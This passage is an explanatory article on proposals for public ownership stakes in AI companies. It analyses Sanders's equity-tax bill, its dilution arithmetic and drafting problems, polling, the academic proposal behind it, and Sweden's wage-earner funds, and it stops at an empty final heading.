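# Public shares and public votes in AI companies as a way to share their profits

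## What a public stake is and why it is proposed for AI companies

A public stake is a block of shares in a company that a government or public fund holds on behalf of citizens. Governments have long held such stakes in oil companies, carmakers, banks and railways. In 2026, American politicians and technology executives began to argue about whether the public should also own part of AI companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The boldest plan is Vermont Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825). It would tax large AI companies once, collect the tax in new shares until the Treasury held half of each company, and put those shares in a public fund. President Donald Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have talked about something much smaller.

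### Shares, boards and funds

A share is a small piece of ownership in a company. Its owner receives part of any profit the company pays out, a payment called a dividend. The owner also has a claim on what the company is worth, and can turn that claim into cash by selling the share. A share can gain value for years while the company pays no dividend. Most shares also carry a vote.

Shareholders influence a company indirectly by electing a board of directors, usually once a year. The board hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, such as a merger. With one vote per share, whoever holds more than half of the shares can normally fill every board seat. Many technology companies instead have dual-class shares, where some shares carry more votes than others, so that founders who own a small part of the company can still outvote everyone else.

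Some countries also give employees a legal right, called codetermination, to elect some of the board's members, even if they own no shares. In German companies with more than 2,000 workers, employees elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. However, the shareholders' side can ultimately choose the chair, who breaks ties.

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund that serves the public through its assets or its returns. Schena (2026) describes the usual kind as one that invests a government's surplus revenue for long-term saving and economic stability. According to Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Texas created the first one in the mid-19th century to pay for schools out of sales of public land. Norway's fund dates from 1990 and invests the country's oil money in thousands of companies around the world so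 that Norway depends less on oil. It now manages well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen. Alaska's fund pays residents a yearly check, which came to $1,000 in 2025. The Norwegian and Alaskan funds began with money that a government had already received from a natural resource, whereas a fund under the Sanders bill would begin with shares that companies in a single industry had to hand over.

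### Why own the companies instead of taxing their profits

The US federal government already taxes company profits at a rate of 21 percent, so advocates of public stakes have to explain what ownership would add. They give several reasons of varying strength.

One argument for a public stake is about jobs. If AI systems take over work that companies now pay people to do, part of the money that went to wages will go to whoever owns the systems, and most households live on wages and own few shares or none. OpenAI seems to have those households in mind in its proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund", which would give every citizen a stake, "including those not invested in financial markets" (quoted in Sanders's 2026 floor speech, *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*). Such a stake would work as insurance, because it should pay most if AI companies prosper at the expense of wages.

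The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) found no evidence of widespread labor market disruption from AI as of July 2026. This only partly weakens the case for a public stake as insurance, since insurance has to be bought before the loss. A more serious objection is that the stake may cover the wrong companies. If a bank replaces half of its clerks with software, much of the gain may go to the bank's own profits, and a fund that owns only AI companies would miss it. A higher tax on profits or investment income would capture the gain whether it went to the bank or to the AI company.

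The argument from losses, which is stronger for a few companies, is that a young company that spends more than it earns has no profit to tax, yet its shares may be worth a lot because investors expect profits later. Private investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion in June 2026, while it was still losing money (Nolan, 2026, *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*). Zuckerman says OpenAI and Anthropic take in tens of billions of dollars in revenue and spend hundreds of billions from investors on computers and energy. US law also lets a company use past losses to offset up to 80 percent of its taxable income in later years, so its tax stays low for a time after it becomes profitable. Sanders told the Senate that he would tax the stock rather than the profits because the stock is "far more valuable".

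But the stock is valuable because of the profits. Write D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on for the money that a company will pay its shareholders in each coming year, and r for the yearly return that investors demand. The shares are then worth roughly

V = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

A fund with a tenth of the shares owns something worth V/10. A permanent 10 percent tax on all those payments would also be worth V/10 to the government, which would need no shares. The remaining differences are timing and durability. The fund has its asset now and could sell some of it, while the government has to wait for its tax revenue. A company can reduce its tax by booking profits abroad, and a later Congress can cut the rate. Neither takes shares out of the fund, though a later Congress could also order the fund to sell. The argument from losses also applies to only some of the companies. Nvidia and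 Microsoft, whose chips and data centers fall within the Sanders bill's definition of AI business, make large profits and pay tax on them.

Sanders's main argument is that AI companies train their models on enormous quantities of writing, code and images that other people made. In his speech he called this work a public resource "far more valuable than oil" and accused the companies of taking it without permission or compensation. Even if he is right, it is unclear why the companies should pay in shares, since a cash levy would settle the same debt, or why the payment should come to half. The debt also seems to be owed to different people from those the fund would pay. The bill refers to "humanity's collective intelligence", and the people who made the work live all over the world, but the checks would go to people in the United States. The bill would also tax builders of data centers, who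 may not have copied anyone's work.

Unlike an ordinary profits tax, a public stake can also give the government some control over a company, by giving it a vote. Sanders told the Senate that the government would use its votes and board seats to block decisions that hurt the public. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) defend public shareholding on similar grounds in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*. Their main concern is whether the public will get a meaningful say as a handful of companies remake the workplace and public debate.

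Governments can also direct companies by passing laws. A regulator can forbid the release of a dangerous AI model without owning shares in its maker. Ownership gives governments influence over some decisions that are hard to write laws about, such as how fast a company should expand. However, the American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, objects that the Sanders bill would put federal representatives with a common agenda on the boards of rival companies, which might then start to act together. The bill forbids the fund from coordinating competitors, but the institute doubts that anyone could enforce the ban while every representative has the same goals.

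A critic can accept these reasons and still ask why the government must take shares, rather than levy a cash tax and either buy shares on the market or send people the money. This objection seems right for a small stake, but the price would make it hard to buy half of an industry. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, put the value of the shares at $7 trillion, more than the federal government collects in taxes in a year. At the same valuations, a 5 percent stake would cost about $700 billion.

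The federal government also runs a deficit, so it would have to borrow to buy shares, and Zuckerman notes that economists on the left and the right have warned about this. John Campbell, a Harvard economist who answered the Kent Clark Center's survey *Sovereign Wealth Funds*, saw no shortage of investment capital in American markets and thought the best use of government revenue was to pay down the national debt. Taking the shares as a tax would avoid the borrowing, but Campbell's point would still apply, since a Treasury that received $7 trillion in shares could in principle sell them to pay down debt.

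### A share of the money and a share of control

Sanders wants both the income from the shares and the votes that come with them, but either can exist without the other. For example, suppose the founders of a very small company own all 100 of its shares, each with one vote, and the company pays $1,000 a year in dividends.

If the company issues 100 new shares without votes to a public fund, the fund collects $500 a year and the founders still decide everything. The company could instead give the government a golden share, a single share that pays no dividend but carries a veto over any sale of the company. The founders would then keep the whole $1,000 but need the government's permission to sell the company. If the fund received 100 new ordinary shares, it would get $500 a year and half of the votes, so it could block any decision that needs a majority but could not pass one alone.

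A public owner with both a share of the profits and a vote may find that the two conflict. The fund gains value when AI companies grow fast, but Sanders said when he introduced the bill that Americans must be able to slow AI down. A government with a veto but no share of the profits would have less to lose by using that veto.

The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel shows that a public stake can also make money without much public say. The Trump administration acquired about 10 percent of the company in 2025 by converting a Biden-era grant into shares, and by July 2026 the stake was worth five times what the government had paid. Wilkins and Tucker, who favor public ownership, complain that public debate played little or no role in the deal.

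The proposals for AI companies differ on the size of the stake, whether a company may refuse, and votes. Altman had been pitching government ownership to administration officials since early 2025, according to reports that Nolan cites. Euronews (2026) reported that he met Sanders in June 2026 at his own request and told him that he supported the principle but not a 50 percent stake. The same week, Trump told reporters that a stake could become "a partnership with the American public", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). His former chief strategist Steve Bannon wants the government to force companies to give up half their equity.

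| Proposal | Size of stake | Compulsory or voluntary | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | 50% | Compulsory | Votes and board seats |
| Bannon | 50% | Compulsory | Not specified |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | No agreed figure; industry estimates of 1–5% | Voluntary | Unsettled |
| Trump's "partnership" | No official figure as of July 2026 | Voluntary, in the form under discussion in June | Unsettled |

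Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from AI, told Nolan in early June that neither Sanders nor the Trump camp had worked out whether a fund would vote its shares. Nine days later, Sanders released the full text of his proposal, which gives the votes to a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI. Trump ordered a plan for a national sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but no such fund existed by June 2026, according to Columbia Gorge News. Anthropic has suggested national funds with stakes in AI, but a person close to the company told the Financial Times that it was not in talks with the administration about transferring its own equity.

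### Public opinion and the state of the bill

The most informative poll is Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). On June 18 and 19, the polling company asked 1,690 American adults about a bill that would make AI companies transfer 50 percent of their stock to "a fund owned by the American public". Support was 69 percent among the half who read that the bill came from "a Senator" and 64 percent among the half who read that it came from Sanders. Each half has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the gap could be chance. Sanders's name seems to reduce support among Republicans, which was 59 percent without it and 48 percent with it, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

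These are high numbers for such a drastic measure, and the wording of the question probably raised them, since it mentioned no cost and offered only degrees of support and opposition. On three other questions in the survey that let respondents say they were unsure or knew too little, between 33 and 56 percent did so. Much of the support was also mild, with 48 of the 69 percentage points coming from people who "somewhat" supported the idea. More people, 81 percent, supported giving the federal government the legal power to block risky AI systems, which requires no shares.

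The question did not contain the word "government" either. When Napolitan News Service (2025) asked voters whether the federal government should take a significant ownership stake in a private company, 23 percent called it appropriate and 56 percent disapproved, although 43 percent favored the Intel deal and 38 percent opposed it. A July 2026 CNBC poll listed by Opinion Today (2026) also found voters wary of government ownership. Americans apparently like the idea of the public owning part of AI more than the idea of the government owning part of a company, but the Sanders bill would create both kinds of ownership.

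Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee the same day (U.S. Senate, 2026). In August, the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2026) still listed Sanders as the only sponsor and the referral as the last action. Mollenkamp, in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, had judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

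Democrats gained ground in the November midterm elections, but Trump keeps his veto (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*). Democrats also disagree among themselves about government shareholding. Jennifer Granholm, energy secretary under President Biden, could accept "a little bit of an ownership slice" for reasons of national security or global competitiveness, but Representative Sean Casten of Illinois called buying stakes in public companies "so, so, so dangerous" (Harder, 2026, *Democrats debate taking a page from Trump's economic playbook*). Both were reacting to the Trump administration's investments, which come to more than $30 billion across nearly 50 deals. None of the Democrats in Harder's article calls for taking half of an AI company.

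In December 2026, the bill appears to be still in committee, as it was in June. Any bill that has not passed when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, so Sanders would have to reintroduce his.

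## How an equity tax would transfer the shares

The Sanders bill, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, would obtain the fund's half of each company through an equity tax, which a company pays by handing over its own shares instead of cash. The company therefore needs no spare cash, and the Treasury does not need to know what the company is worth, because half of the shares is half of the company at any price. The tax also reaches owners abroad. *Sharing the Algorithm*, the 2025 law article by Bearer-Friend and Polcz on which the bill builds, gives the example of a Saudi sovereign wealth fund that invests in an American AI company. The United States cannot impose a wealth tax on the Saudi fund, but it can shrink that fund's stake by imposing an equity tax on the company.

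### Which companies would owe the tax

A corporation or partnership would owe the tax once it took in more than $200 million from AI in a calendar year. The test uses gross receipts, the money that comes in before the company subtracts its costs, so a company that loses money can still owe. Receipts count if they come from activities related to any of these:

- AI data centers. A site counts if it develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase that the bill leaves undefined. It also counts, whatever runs on it, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has equipment either to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or to cool its hardware with liquid.
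- AI computing hardware. This means chips, and computers, network equipment and storage systems that contain chips, if they "will be used" in an AI data center or to train or run AI models at scale.
- Large AI models. Developing, distributing or selling a model counts if its training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 12 days to do that many.
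- Advanced robotics. This covers research on, and production of, machines that use AI to do commercial or industrial tasks with some independence from human control.

The Treasury would adjust the 10²⁵ threshold every year to account for better training methods. If developers learn to build an equally good model with half the computation, the threshold should fall by about half.

A company would owe half of its stock once its AI receipts passed $200 million, and nothing before then. It could not avoid the tax by splitting in two, because the bill adds together the receipts of companies under common control. But a laboratory with nothing to sell would owe nothing yet, even if investors valued it at tens of billions of dollars. That fits poorly with Sanders's argument for taxing stock, which was that these companies' stock is worth so much more than their profits.

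### From 100 shares to 200

The bill taxes the company, which can't hand over its existing shares because they belong to the shareholders. To pay a 50 percent tax, the company therefore has to create enough new shares for the Treasury to own half of the larger total. As the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* explains, a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100.

The same reasoning works for any fraction. Suppose a company has N shares and must hand over a fraction s of itself. If it issues x new shares, the government's fraction is x/(N + x). Setting this equal to s and solving for x gives

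x = N × s/(1 − s)

Someone who owned a fraction f of the company before the tax owns f × (1 − s) afterwards. For a company with 100 shares, the numbers are:

| Fraction handed over | New shares | Total shares afterwards | What an owner of 10 shares has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.26 | 105.26 | 9.5% of the company |
| 20% | 25 | 125 | 8% |
| 50% | 100 | 200 | 5% |

This fall in each owner's fraction is called dilution. Companies dilute their owners whenever they sell new shares, but a sale brings in money. Suppose the company is worth $1,000, or $10 a share. If an investor pays $1,000 for 100 new shares, the company is then worth $2,000, and the owner's 5 percent is still worth $100. Under the tax, the company receives nothing for the 100 new shares, so it is still worth $1,000 and the owner's 5 percent is worth $50.

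If AI companies lost value, the fund would lose as much as all the other owners together, because it would own half of each company. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders promised in its announcement of the bill that the companies would bear such losses and the federal government would not. This is right only in that the government would have paid nothing for its shares.

The new shares must also be divided among share classes in the same proportions as the existing shares, which affects how many votes the Treasury receives in a company with dual-class shares. Suppose the founders hold 10 shares with ten votes each and other investors hold 90 shares with one vote each, giving the founders 100 of the 190 votes. If the Treasury received 100 one-vote shares, it would own half of the company but have only 100 of 290 votes, about a third. Under the bill, it would receive 10 ten-vote shares and 90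 one-vote shares, and so have exactly half of the votes. The founders would fall from 53 percent of the votes to 26 percent.

A company's charter normally caps the number of shares it may issue, and raising the cap requires a shareholder vote. The bill overrides both the cap and the vote, so shareholders could not block the tax by refusing to authorize new shares.

### Later share issues and buybacks

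Each time the company issues more shares, it would owe the Treasury an equal number. Sanders's staff call the tax "one-time" in the summary that accompanied the Senate bill, but that is true only in the sense that the fund's fraction should not rise above half. If a company that now has 200 shares sells 20 to an investor, it must issue another 20 to the Treasury, for a total of 240. The Treasury keeps its half instead of falling to 45 percent, and the investor gets 8.3 percent of the company instead of 9.1 percent. Raising money by selling new shares, known as outside equity, would therefore cost the existing owners more.

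The rule also applies to shares that a company gives its staff, and AI companies pay their staff partly in shares. The tax is due when an employee receives the shares, even if the company promised them before the bill became law. To give an engineer 1,000 shares, the company would have to hand over another 1,000 as tax. It could not avoid this by buying existing shares on the market for her, because the bill treats any share paid to an employee as newly issued.

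The rules on buybacks are less well drafted. A company might try to shrink its tax by buying back some of its shares first, so the bill counts those shares as if the company had not bought them back. But if a company with 100 shares has bought back 20 and must still issue 100 to the Treasury, the Treasury will hold 100 of 180 shares, or 56 percent, but another clause of the bill sets its holding at 50 percent. The bill also sets no start date for counting buybacks, although large technology companies have been buying back their shares for years.

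Buybacks after the tax could raise the government's stake above 50 percent. The American Action Forum describes the stake as permanently fixed at that level, but nothing in the bill prevents an increase. If the company bought back 10 of the 100 private shares and the fund kept all 100 of its own, the fund would own 100 of the remaining 190 shares and, with one vote per share, a majority of the votes.

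### Splitting AI from everything else

Many companies that build AI also sell other things. Under the bill, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, would make each of them separate its AI business from the rest within 90 days after the bill became law. A company that crossed the $200 million threshold later would have 90 days from then. The tax would apply only to the separated AI company.

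The separation has to be almost total. The AI company could not run, own shares in or lend money to a business outside AI. It also could not share a director or senior officer with such a business or enter a joint venture with one, so a data-center company could not build a power plant jointly with an electric utility. A company with another line of business could not own the AI company, so Google's parent, Alphabet, would have to sell its AI laboratory or give its own shareholders separate shares in it.

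The ban on outside holders may go further than Sanders intends, because the bill does not define "held". If owning a few shares counts, Microsoft would have to give up its stake in OpenAI, and pension funds and index funds might have to sell their AI shares too.

The R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, a free-market critique, calls the forced separation "massively destabilizing". The title exaggerates, but the objection seems right about a 90-day deadline. In three months, a company would have to divide its staff, patents, debts and customer contracts, along with computers that both halves use. The bill has no rule for dividing them, and managers would have good reason to leave the most valuable patents and customers on the untaxed side.

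It is also unclear what would happen to a company that missed the deadline. One clause delays the tax until the separation is complete. The next imposes it on "the separated entity" when the deadline passes, although that entity may not exist by then.

Separating out the AI businesses makes the fund's estimated value of $7 trillion hard to check. That figure implies that the taxed businesses are worth about $14 trillion. Microsoft and Amazon have stock market values as whole companies, but their AI businesses have no separate ones, and Sen. Bernie Sanders's office did not show in its announcement how it had valued them.

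### A model developer, a chipmaker and a cloud company

The tax would clearly apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, which train models above the threshold, take in far more than $200 million and have little other business to split off. It is less clear whether it would apply to companies that build products on someone else's model. A firm that sells a legal assistant running on Claude has not trained a model, but it may be "distributing" one that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. If so, it could also owe half of its shares once its sales passed $200 million. A developer that was purely a nonprofit would seem to owe nothing, because the bill taxes stock and partnership interests and a nonprofit has neither.

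Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, also makes chips for video games. The tax would apply only to the AI chips, so Nvidia would have to put its gaming business into a company with different directors, even though both companies would need many of the same designs and engineers. Some chips can be used for either purpose, and their tax treatment would depend on how the customer used them after the sale.

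The bill would also tax hardware companies for which AI is a sideline. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) lists Dell among the companies that would owe, along with Nvidia, Tesla and the driverless-taxi company Waymo. Dell could keep its office laptop business out of the tax by splitting it off. But a chipmaker with $30 billion in sales, of which $300 million came from AI data centers, would have to split off the business that makes up that 1 percent of sales and hand over half of it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest a better test, under which a supplier owes the tax only if AI companies provide more than a set portion of its revenue.

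The definition of an AI data center can cover sites that cloud companies, which rent out computing power, use for other work. A site can qualify on its electrical capacity and cooling alone, so a 30-megawatt, liquid-cooled site that stored hospital records and ran airline bookings would count. A tax bill that another senator, Mark Warner, introduced in July 2026 counts a site only if at least 20 percent of its use is for developing or running AI, according to the Tax Foundation. In a 2026 Senate Finance Committee white paper on a data-center tax, Senator Ron Wyden acknowledges that a general definition of a data center would be broad without exceptions.

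Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) compares separating a big technology company's AI from its other business to separating online from offline business in 1998. The bill's wording makes this even harder. Suppose Microsoft splits off its AI business, and the remaining company keeps selling office software with an AI assistant inside. If selling the software counts as distributing a model, the remaining company becomes an AI company as soon as the assistant brings in $200 million, and it has to split again.

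Meta might escape most of the tax, although Sanders attacked its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, when he introduced the bill. Nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising. If that doesn't count as AI revenue, Meta may owe little. If it does count because the advertising system runs in AI data centers, then almost any business with large computers could be an AI company.

The Treasury would have to settle such cases by regulation. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect this and do not see it as a reason to reject the tax, since Congress also left much of the work of defining "income" to the Treasury and the courts. They suggest that officials could look at what a company tells its investors, customers and journalists. A company that advertised its AI to investors would then find it harder to tell the tax authorities that it had none. This approach is sensible for an ordinary tax, where a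 mistake costs a company some money and it can claim a refund, but less reassuring when a borderline ruling decides who owns half of the company.

### Penalties and moves abroad

The bill would require any business that buys more than about $25 million of AI products or services in a year to report the seller and the amount to the tax authorities, who could then identify companies that owe the tax. Bearer-Friend and Polcz had proposed a similar rule because people comply better with a tax when someone else reports the transaction.

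A company that handed over too few shares would face a rate of 60 percent instead of 50. With s = 0.6, the formula gives 150 new shares for a company with 100, so the owner of 10 shares would be left with 4 percent and the government would hold a majority. Because the higher rate applies to any underpayment, a company that fell one share short would owe about 50 more shares. Existing tax law excuses underpayments made in good faith and with reasonable cause. That exception would probably apply here, since the bill puts the new penalty in a section of the tax code that it covers.

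The penalty may also be larger than Sanders intends. He presumably wants the government to hold a total of 60 percent of the shares, but the bill adds the penalty to the tax instead of replacing the tax with it. Under a literal reading, a company that had handed over nothing would owe the 100 shares due under the tax plus another 150 as the penalty. The government would then hold 250 of 350 shares, or 71 percent.

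The penalty for failing to file a tax return would be $1 million. Leddy notes in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that the standard penalties for not filing would no longer apply. A million dollars is very little to a company that stands to lose half of its shares, so the 60 percent rate would have to be the main incentive to comply.

The bill also tries to stop companies from leaving the United States. In an inversion, an American company becomes foreign on paper by arranging for a foreign company to acquire it, often keeping the same owners and managers. Federal law already treats the foreign company as American for tax purposes if the American company's former shareholders end up with at least 80 percent of it. For AI companies, the bill would lower that threshold to more than 50 percent.

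Even if most of its shareholders were new, the foreign company would count as American if its managers mainly worked in the United States and at least a quarter of the group's employees, pay, assets or income was there. A San Francisco company that moved its legal home to Ireland but kept its executives and engineers in California would still owe the tax. The bill makes an exception for a company that does substantial business in its new home country.

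These rules cover companies that leave the United States, but founders could register a new company abroad from the start. It is unclear whether they would avoid the tax by doing so. The tax applies to "any corporation or partnership" with enough AI receipts, and the definition does not mention nationality. Read literally, it would cover the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, though the United States would find it much harder to make TSMC issue shares than an American company. Sanders probably means only American companies, since the rule against inversions would have little point if the tax already applied to foreign ones.

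### The proposal behind the bill

Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, law professors at George Washington University and the University of California, Davis, left open several choices that the bill settles. They cite an earlier case in which shares were used as compensation for harvested data. In March 2025, a US judge approved a settlement that gave people who had sued the facial-recognition company Clearview AI a 23 percent stake in it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz's proposal would instead make a generative AI company pay the whole public, and they discuss three forms the payment could take.

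In the simplest version, a company issues more of the kinds of shares it already has. Companies know how to do this, and private investors who hold the same shares will want the same dividends as the public does. However, the public would then own part of the whole company, including businesses unrelated to AI. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also worry that the public would get different control rights in different companies. This seems overstated, because if each company issues every kind of share in proportion to its existing shares, the public gets the same fraction of the votes everywhere. The influence of those votes would still vary. A tenth of the votes can swing a decision in a company with scattered owners, but not in one whose founders hold a majority.

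Alternatively, a company could move its AI into a new entity and hand over part of that entity. The public would then own only AI, and every company would have the same structure. But if the parent company were the only other owner, nobody else would be checking that the profits stayed in the entity. The parent could, for example, overcharge it for computing. The public might also be unable to sell its shares.

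The remaining design is a special share whose terms Congress would write, such as board seats, voting rights or a claim on profits. Congress could use it to take only votes or only profits. However, corporations, partnerships and limited liability companies would each need their own version.

The bill breaks up the company first and then uses matching shares. This keeps unrelated businesses out of the fund and leaves the AI company with private shareholders who can watch its managers. But a breakup is far more drastic than what Bearer-Friend and Polcz proposed, since in their version the parent could keep the rest of its AI entity.

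The bill also differs from their article in the size of the stake. "We do not envision a controlling interest being remitted", they wrote, and they wanted a one-time tax for this reason. A 5 percent equity tax every year would leave private owners with less than half of a company after 14 years (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49). They did not name a rate, and they admit that their aims for it conflict. They wanted it to give the public enough say to address the harms of AI and enough profit to compensate workers and creators, while driving away as little private investment as possible.

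Half of a company is just short of a majority, so Sanders could say that he has respected their limit. In practice, half would often give the fund control, because some private shareholders do not vote. If the owners of a fifth of the private shares did not vote, the fund would cast 50 of every 90 votes. The matching rule would also keep the fund's stake at half indefinitely, whereas a stake from a truly one-time tax would shrink as the company issued more shares.

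Bearer-Friend and Polcz support the bill anyway. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they wrote that Sanders had "put our idea into practice" and presented the size of the stake as an advantage because it would raise so much revenue. They did not explain how a stake of half the company fits with their earlier position on control.

Assaf Harpaz, a tax scholar at the University of Georgia, reviewed their article in *SSRN Review & Roundup* in October 2025, eight months before Sanders introduced the bill. He called the article insightful but wanted to know more about which companies would owe the tax and who would benefit. He also asked whether the United States would become less competitive and innovative if it alone adopted such a tax. The bill uses numerical thresholds, which have gaps, to determine which companies would owe the tax. It names the American people as the beneficiaries,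 though Congress would still decide how to pay them.

The proposal does much less to address competition. Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that an equity tax would slow AI development somewhat, but they accept this because they think the harms of AI are greater. The rule against inversions may keep American companies from leaving, but it wouldn't affect Chinese competitors that never owed the tax.

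## Other ways for the public to acquire shares

The Sanders bill would take half of each AI company in one step. Most earlier plans would have transferred a few shares a year, taking decades to build up a large stake. A slow transfer gives companies time to adapt and opponents time to repeal it, as happened in Sweden, the only country that has set up collective ownership funds under workers' control. OpenAI has since suggested that AI companies could give the public some of their shares.

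### Sweden's wage-earner funds

The Swedish plan grew out of a problem with the unions' wage policy. LO, the confederation of Sweden's blue-collar unions, bargained for the same pay for the same work at every company, whatever the employer could afford. For example, an efficient engineering firm might be able to pay a worker 120 kronor an hour and a textile mill only 100. If both pay 100, the engineering firm keeps 20 kronor an hour that its workers might have won by bargaining alone. The better the policy worked, the more of this money went to the owners of Sweden's most successful companies.

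LO asked one of its economists, Rudolf Meidner, to find a remedy. Meidner (1978), in *Employee Investment Funds*, aimed to deal with these "excess profits", slow the concentration of wealth among industry's traditional owners, and give employees more influence over the economy. He also ruled out anything that would discourage investment, raise companies' costs or open new pay gaps between workers. Ordinary profit-sharing would open such a gap, because the engineering workers would get a bonus and the textile workers nothing. A cash tax on profits would take money that companies might have invested. If companies instead issued new shares to collective funds, the funds would gain part of the ownership without taking cash out of the companies.

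LO's congress endorsed the plan in 1976. Companies with more than 50 or 100 employees would have issued shares worth 10 to 20 percent of each year's profits to union-controlled funds, according to *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists* (Westerberg 2022). At first, a company's own workers would have decided how to vote the shares. Once the stake was large enough, boards appointed by the national unions would have taken over, according to OnLabor's *A Swedish Answer to Labor’s 8 Trillion Question*. Meidner told a union magazine that the purpose was to "deprive the old capital owners of their power".

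The speed of the transfer depends on how large a company's profits are compared with its value. Suppose a company is worth V and has N shares, so that each share is worth V/N. If it earns a profit of rV in a year, it must issue shares worth 0.2rV, which is 0.2rN shares. The total rises from N to N(1 + 0.2r), while the private owners still have N. If this happens every year and the fund never sells, the private owners' fraction after t years is

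1/(1 + 0.2r)ᵗ

With r at 10 percent, the private fraction falls to half after about 35 years, because 1.02³⁵ ≈ 2.

| Yearly profit as a share of company value | New shares per 100 existing shares | Years until the fund holds half |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | 174 |
| 5% | 1 | 70 |
| 10% | 2 | 35 |
| 20% | 4 | 18 |

New Politics' *Why no socialism in Sweden?* puts the time to reach a majority at 20 to 35 years, which corresponds to profits of roughly 10 to 18 percent of company value. OnLabor mentions a projection for Volvo in which the employees would have working control after five years and a majority within 20. By the formula, a fund that needs 20 years to reach half owns about 16 percent after five, which can be enough to control a company whose other shareholders are scattered and seldom vote.

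The same rule would work slowly on AI companies. A company that was losing money would issue no shares, and one that investors valued at 50 times its yearly profit would need 174 years to give the public half of its shares. This would burden young companies less, but the public would miss the rise in value that comes before the profits, and Sanders wants to tax that rise. A multinational could also slow the transfer by booking its profits abroad, a problem that Meidner's report covers in its own section.

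The leaders of the Social Democratic Party, LO's political ally, considered the plan too radical. A joint version in 1978 kept the compulsory share issue but covered only companies with more than 500 employees. In 1981, a group led by Kjell-Olof Feldt, who became finance minister the following year, dropped the compulsory issue and proposed that the funds use tax revenue to buy shares at market prices. When the party congress adopted this version, delegates rose and sang the "Internationale".

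The 1983 law created five regional funds within the public pension system. Their money came from a 0.2 percent payroll charge and a 20 percent tax on profits above 500,000 kronor. Each fund could receive up to 400 million kronor a year until 1990, for a combined maximum of 14 billion kronor over seven years. Union representatives held seven of the nine seats on each board. However, no fund could hold more than 8 percent of the votes in a listed company, and it could pass only half of those votes to the local union. Meidner's plan would have made shareholders give up part of their companies, whereas the law only made companies pay a modest tax.

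At the end of 1991, the funds were worth 20.1 billion kronor. Together they owned 2.6 percent of the Stockholm stock exchange, which made them its eighth-largest owner.

The wage-earner funds' investment record was mediocre. Sweden's National Audit Office found that they had trailed the most comparable index by 5 percent on average and would have ended up with 20 percent more money if they had bought bonds. The National Insurance Board put the shortfall against the stock market at only 1.5 percent. *Swedish wage-earner funds* (Pontusson and Kuruvilla, 1992) concluded that the funds had generally met their financial targets. Much of the disagreement comes from the periods covered. The paper's figures stop in 1989, when the funds were 7.7 billion kronor ahead of the return they owed the pension system. Swedish share prices then fell, and by the end of 1991 the funds were 2.3 billion kronor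 behind.

The funds clearly failed as a way to influence companies. In 1990, one of them had a large holding in the clothing company H&M and wanted to put an outside candidate on the board, but the majority owner refused. The funds could have pooled their votes to take over large companies, but they never did. They had more say in the small unlisted companies they invested in, where the 8 percent limit did not apply, but the government later sold those stakes for about half their estimated value.

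Businesses never accepted the funds, although the law had left out nearly everything that threatened businesses. The employers' confederation had campaigned against the idea since 1978. Between September 1981 and August 1982, public opposition rose from 38 to 57 percent and support fell from 27 to 15 percent. On October 4, 1983, between 75,000 and 100,000 people joined a march organized by the employers, one of the largest demonstrations in Swedish history.

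The campaign helped weaken the plan, but it probably did not decide elections. The Social Democrats won in 1982 despite those polls, and won again in 1985, when voters ranked the funds sixteenth among the issues they cared about. The funds seem to have been vulnerable mainly because few people would miss them. Their returns went to the pension system, so no household received a payment it could trace to them. Sweden had also deregulated its financial markets in the 1980s, which undercut the Social Democrats' argument that industry needed the funds' capital.

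New Politics blames the plan's failure mainly on the centralization of the unions behind it rather than on business opposition. This explanation has some merit, since Meidner would eventually have given the votes to national union boards, and critics complained that ordinary employees would gain little power. But the Social Democrats repeatedly softened the plan in the face of employers' resistance, so it is hard to treat that resistance as secondary.

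A center-right government under Carl Bildt took office in 1991, and its first bill was to abolish the funds. It sold the shares and spread the money so widely that a later Social Democratic government could not reassemble it. About 6.5 billion kronor went to two new venture capital companies, Atle and Bure, and the firms that had paid the most tax became major owners of them. A larger part went to research foundations and universities. Bure later invested in private schools and hospitals, which was far from what Meidner had intended.

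The Swedish funds lasted less than eight years before a new government ended them, so a public stake may be no more durable than a tax. A fund that paid every household a yearly check might have been harder to abolish.

### A few shares every year

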